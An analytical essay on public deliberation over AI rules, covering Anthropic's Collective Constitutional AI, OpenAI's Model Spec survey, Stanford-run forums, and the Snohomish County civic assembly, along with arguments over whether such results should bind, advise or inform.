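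In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to let members of the public write a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected this to cause little bias, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter may have excluded the other 42 percent, and some of them may still deal with AI, for example when a chatbot answers their call to the bank. The news site Democracy Technologies accepted that the filter was practical but questioned how representative the group was.

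The exercise in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) was opinion mapping, because participants had no experts to question and no discussion, although Anthropic calls it an online deliberative process. Participants saw instructions, a page of frequently asked questions and the statements on Polis. They knew the result would be rules for training a chatbot.

The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Removing impractical demands makes sense when the aim is a list of training principles, but it means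 the final list cannot show whether the public wanted anything from Anthropic besides better principles.

### From votes to a trained model

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the estimated support in each group. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72).

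The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an estimate of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance partly determined which statements near the cut-off were included.

Three of the researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain extra weight just because several people had submitted it. Finally, they turned each statement into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

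*Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that this process is a kind of majority rule, but the cut-off was stricter, since a statement needed support from both groups. A bigger concern may be that the rule excludes both sides' statements on a question that divides the public, because neither will get 85 percent support in both groups. The model's behaviour on that question will then depend on the rest of its training, which the company controls. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, principles calling for friendly and honest answers do not settle how it should respond when a user shares a bad poem.

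About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. To test the effect of these differences, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept the rest of the training the same.

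The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful. In comparisons of harmfulness, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which means one would win about 53 comparisons out of 100. This difference was only just statistically significant. It is also unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

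The clearest difference was on a test of stereotypes, which measures whether a model answers from prejudice when the accompanying text does not contain the answer. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

On another test, which compares a model's answers with opinion polls, the public's model resembled Americans in every political group slightly less than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give a political opinion. People can have strong political views and still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, which a developer who trained a model to imitate poll answers would have missed.

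None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. Participants could therefore check whether their idea was on the list, but not whether it had changed the model's behaviour.

The model was a small experimental version of Claude, according to Democracy Technologies. The research had its most visible effect on Anthropic's products in 2024, when the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the research for it.

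### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It said the results would not bind the company. The teams used very different methods, including the moral graph and generative social choice. OpenAI later reported that many teams had found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Converse had found similar instability in people's survey answers.

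OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey the company ran that year on its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The survey covered about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Spec itself. About a third of them lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 people for each of the other countries. With a sample that small, the margin of error when opinion is evenly divided is 16 percentage points, so the survey could not show much about national differences.

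To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent is hard to interpret. Much of the Spec can be read in different ways, and OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' because of that training rather than because the Spec matches their views. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other. If they agreed 80 percent of the time, no single set of rules could be expected to do better than the Spec, while 95 percent would suggest that OpenAI's rules were out of step with a fairly united public.

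OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, though one person could not do this for a million participants. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

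Company staff decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content, rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off a decision on erotica. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as what could happen if anyone could mass-produce targeted political messages, or what erotica might mean for children's safety. These concerns are reasonable, and a briefing could have explained them to participants, who might then have agreed or disagreed with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate, and that it did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

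### Forums run by Stanford

Meta has come closer to deliberation by commissioning forums from Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. In 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed how the company should deal with bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Both forums followed the procedure of a deliberative poll, and Stanford's automated platform moderated the groups.

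Majorities in all four countries ended up accepting that a chatbot may use past conversations to improve its answers, and that it may behave like a human, provided that users are informed. This condition is useful because the company learns from it what its permission depends on. But a company could claim to meet it with a sentence in the terms of service or with a reminder in every conversation, and the participants probably had something more specific in mind. To object, they would need a second meeting or a seat on whatever body checks compliance.

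In 2025 the same laboratory organised a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as making purchases on a user's behalf. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to choose questions that suit its own product, and if all the companies accept a recommendation, none loses customers to a less scrupulous rival. But the companies may still share interests that differ from the public's. For example, they might all prefer that participants discuss how agents should ask for permission rather than who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

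The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues sacrifice depth for reach. Several times a year, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on some of each other's answers using Remesh. They receive no balanced briefing and do not talk to each other, so the results are best read as a survey with some opinion mapping. The dialogues are valuable because repeating them can reveal changes in attitudes, which a single forum cannot do, however good the discussion. If similar samples answer the same question differently a year apart, attitudes have probably changed, even if the question's wording is flawed.

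### An assembly in Snohomish County

Public bodies have mostly held deliberations about their own use of AI. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly after journalists reported that officials in Washington's cities were using ChatGPT to answer constituents' emails and draft policy. The county council approved the assembly by three votes to one, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*.

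Thousands of residents received letters, and the organisers chose a demographically balanced group from those who replied. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. Reports differ on how many took part. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* lists 40 residents starting work in May 2026, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. But KNKX, a local radio station whose reporter attended, gives 29 in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), as does Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

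KNKX reports that one recommendation won 79 percent of the final vote, which suggests that 29 people voted rather than 40, because 23 votes out of 29 is 79 percent and no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to that figure. If 40 people did start, more than a quarter were missing at the end, and it would be useful to know whether they had anything in common.

Members spent about 40 hours on the subject over three weekends. They questioned law professors, technologists and executives, and studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. Some were annoyed to learn how much the county had already decided without them. Members also acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an automated operator that did not treat the call as urgent. Such scenes make a risk vivid, but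 nobody seems to have acted out a tired human operator mishandling a call.

No county staff spoke, because the county executive's office kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members complained that they could not question the people they were writing rules for. Staff could have steered the group towards convenient rules, but they could also have explained which rules were workable. The organisers could have let staff answer questions in writing, or in a session where a critic of the county's policy also spoke.

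Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 percent to pass. KNKX reports that 35 passed, including telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system, having humans make all final decisions, and setting up an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees. The final report also lists several dozen recommendations that won between 50 and 80 percent as having "broad support".

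The recommendation that won 79 percent was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It got 23 of 29 votes, one short of the 24 it needed. But even in so small a sample, 24 votes out of 29 are decent evidence that most residents would agree after the same process, because the margin of error of about 14 points would still leave roughly two thirds in favour.

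The facilitators limited discussion to matters within the county's control. One member, Jessica Rhodes, said they had been dismissive of the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, and after some argument the organisers added them as an appendix.

A group from the assembly was due to present the report to the council on 8 July. A few days later, Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported that the council had recognized the assembly's work, but this does not commit the council to anything. Councillors told KNKX that they would consider adopting the recommendations into law. According to a HeraldNet editorial in January, the council was expected to announce which proposals it would carry out and why, and there would be an independent evaluation.

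### The campaign for a citizens' track

A county can decide how its own staff use AI but has little influence over models that companies sell worldwide. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizens to have a regular part in international talks and proposes combining local "community assemblies" with global citizen deliberation. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation, where Ovadya works.

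In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. By September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for local organisers. So far the campaign has proposed deliberation but not carried it out. It would need to decide how to combine hundreds of local conversations, each with its own subject and volunteers, into advice that diplomats can use. If each assembly chooses its own questions, the results will suit local needs but be hard to compare. Asking every assembly a few common questions would make comparison possible and still leave room for local ones.

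### Whether results should bind, advise or inform

Organisers can give a result more or less authority. A binding result settles the matter. If a result is advisory, the decision-maker must consider the recommendations and reply to them. A result that only informs is evidence the decision-maker may use or ignore, like a poll. Snohomish County's assembly was advisory, if the council replies as expected. The companies' exercises produced results that only informed, since nothing obliged the companies to act on them or, in most cases, to respond.

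Binding results give participants a reason to take the task seriously and prevent officials from choosing only the recommendations they like. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known case against them in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that the public has no obligation to defer to a mini-public, and that asking people to do so means asking them to obey blindly.

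Her argument starts from two claims supporters make about mini-publics, that their members resemble the population and that deliberation improves the members' views. These claims conflict by the end of the process, because the more the members have learned and changed their minds, the less they think like people who did not take part. The members are also not accountable to those people, who did not elect them and cannot remove them. A citizen who disagrees with the conclusion also cannot tell whether the majority shares her values or whether she would have sided with the minority.

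Suppose 100 people deliberate about whether chatbots should be allowed to give legal advice. Fifty start in favour and 50 against. Twenty of the opponents change their minds, nobody moves the other way, and the final vote is 70 to 30 in favour. A citizen who opposes the idea hears that 70 percent of an informed group supported it. But only 20 of the 50 initial opponents changed their minds, so the best guess is that she would still have been opposed after hearing what they heard. If 40 of the 50 had changed their minds, she would have a much better reason to reconsider. Organisers can publish these figures if they survey participants beforehand, but citizens' assemblies often skip that survey.

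Defenders of mini-publics reply that citizens already defer to legislators, judges and doctors, since nobody can study every issue. Lafont can answer that voters can remove legislators, and that courts must give reasons and allow appeals. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren offer a more promising reply. They suggest that people use a mini-public as a trusted source of information. A voter without time to study a proposal may reasonably rely on a group of people like her who did study it and had nothing to gain. Her trust is not blind, because she is still free to ignore them.

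A referendum can also follow the mini-public, as in British Columbia. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion much more widely, and about two thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change the following year. The assembly helped bring a question that politicians had avoided to the public, who made the decision. Lafont accepts this kind of use. She objects to mini-publics that replace public debate and welcomes those that provoke or inform it.

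A country cannot hold a referendum every time a company revises its chatbot's rules, so if a mini-public doesn't make these decisions, the company's employees usually will. The public didn't elect the employees either, and unlike a mini-public, they don't resemble the public. Lafont's objection therefore counts against claiming that the public has decided how a chatbot should behave, but it is a weaker reason to prefer that employees decide. A legislature could let a mini-public set rules on specified subjects while keeping the power to overturn them, so that voters could hold legislators responsible.

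### Giving authority to a summary

The case against making results binding is stronger when a language model has written them. Revel and Pénigaud object to letting AI determine public decisions, and the model's summary may also be wrong.

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a hypothetical state that receives 15,000 responses about health care in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses concern access to care for undocumented residents, but an AI model files them under "access and affordability". The model also reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure" when some participants favour rural clinics and others favour urban hospitals. Neither the participants nor the organisers can easily notice these mistakes.

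If the report is advisory, an official who has to choose where to build will soon find it unhelpful and can ask people again. But a binding report would force the official to act on an agreement that never existed, and the people who disagreed would lose without a vote. Every institution that followed the "will of humanity" signal would run the same risk.

A workable rule would be to make a text binding only if participants have read it and voted on it. The 35 recommendations in Snohomish County would qualify. OpenAI's proposals would not, because no participant saw them. The public's constitution for Claude would not qualify either, because participants voted on the original statements but not on the merged and reworded principles. Weinberg similarly recommends having participants check and correct a model's summary before it goes to decision-makers.

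### Cheap legitimacy for companies

A company that consults the public about its own product usually chooses the questions, recruits the participants, interprets their answers and decides what to do. If it adopts only the changes it would have made anyway, the consultation has had no effect, but the company can still say that the public helped write its rules. OpenAI describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but a survey of 1,000 people cannot do that when the company is free to ignore the results.

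An organizer's choice of questions matters as much as its freedom to ignore the answers. These exercises mostly asked people how a chatbot should talk or what an agent should be allowed to do. They did not ask whether the company should build a more powerful model, how quickly, or who should be able to stop it. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down could take part in all of them without getting a chance to vote for that. Snohomish County's members faced a milder version of this problem. They discovered that the county was already using the tools, but they could still propose restrictions on them.

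The companies have been more open about their methods than many governments are. Anthropic's researchers published the votes and the code they used to select statements. OpenAI published its data, listed the proposals it had adopted and those it had rejected, and named legitimacy as a concern about its own method. Critics can use these disclosures to check the work. A company can also learn a good deal from a survey without claiming any legitimacy from it, as it does from ordinary market research, and this is acceptable if the company describes the survey accurately.

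A company that wants to claim more should give up some control. It could let an independent body choose the questions and write the briefing. Before seeing any results, it could promise to adopt every proposal that wins, say, 80 percent support unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing. If a reason involves security risks that the company cannot disclose, an outside auditor could examine it. Because such a promise would constrain the company, the public could take it as a sign of good faith. It would also make the results easier to assess, because anyone could check a year later how many of the winning proposals the company had carried out.

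### What public institutions lack

Governments have a better claim than companies to act for the public, but Weinberg argues that most are not ready to run large deliberations with AI. They have few staff who can evaluate the software, so they depend on vendors. They often waive or do not use their right to inspect how a system works. Governments have developed international norms for monitoring voting technology, but there is no established standard or certification for AI that summarises what thousands of citizens have said. A few AI companies and civic technology firms control most of the tools and can change or withdraw them at any time.

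Weinberg thinks money should go to these problems ahead of better AI. He recommends hiring technical staff, making audits a condition of renewing contracts, paying for open-source platforms, and giving participants a way to complain when a summary misrepresents them. He proposes that evaluators disqualify any tool that leaves out dissenting or unusual views more often than a human summariser does. Evaluators could test this fairly cheaply by taking a set of real comments, adding 20 that make an unusual point, and having several tools and several people summarise the whole set. If four of five human summaries mention the point but only one of a tool's five does, the government should not buy that tool.

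His claim that the technology for large-scale deliberation already exists is more doubtful, because that technology has had little testing with groups larger than a few people. But the shortage of skilled staff would be a problem even for a government that consulted its citizens without AI. Snohomish County's assembly was small enough for its members to read each other's notes on a classroom wall, so the county did not need software to summarise them. If the council adopts the members' proposal for an oversight board, the board will have to classify the county's AI systems by risk and arrange audits, and the county will need people who know how to do both.
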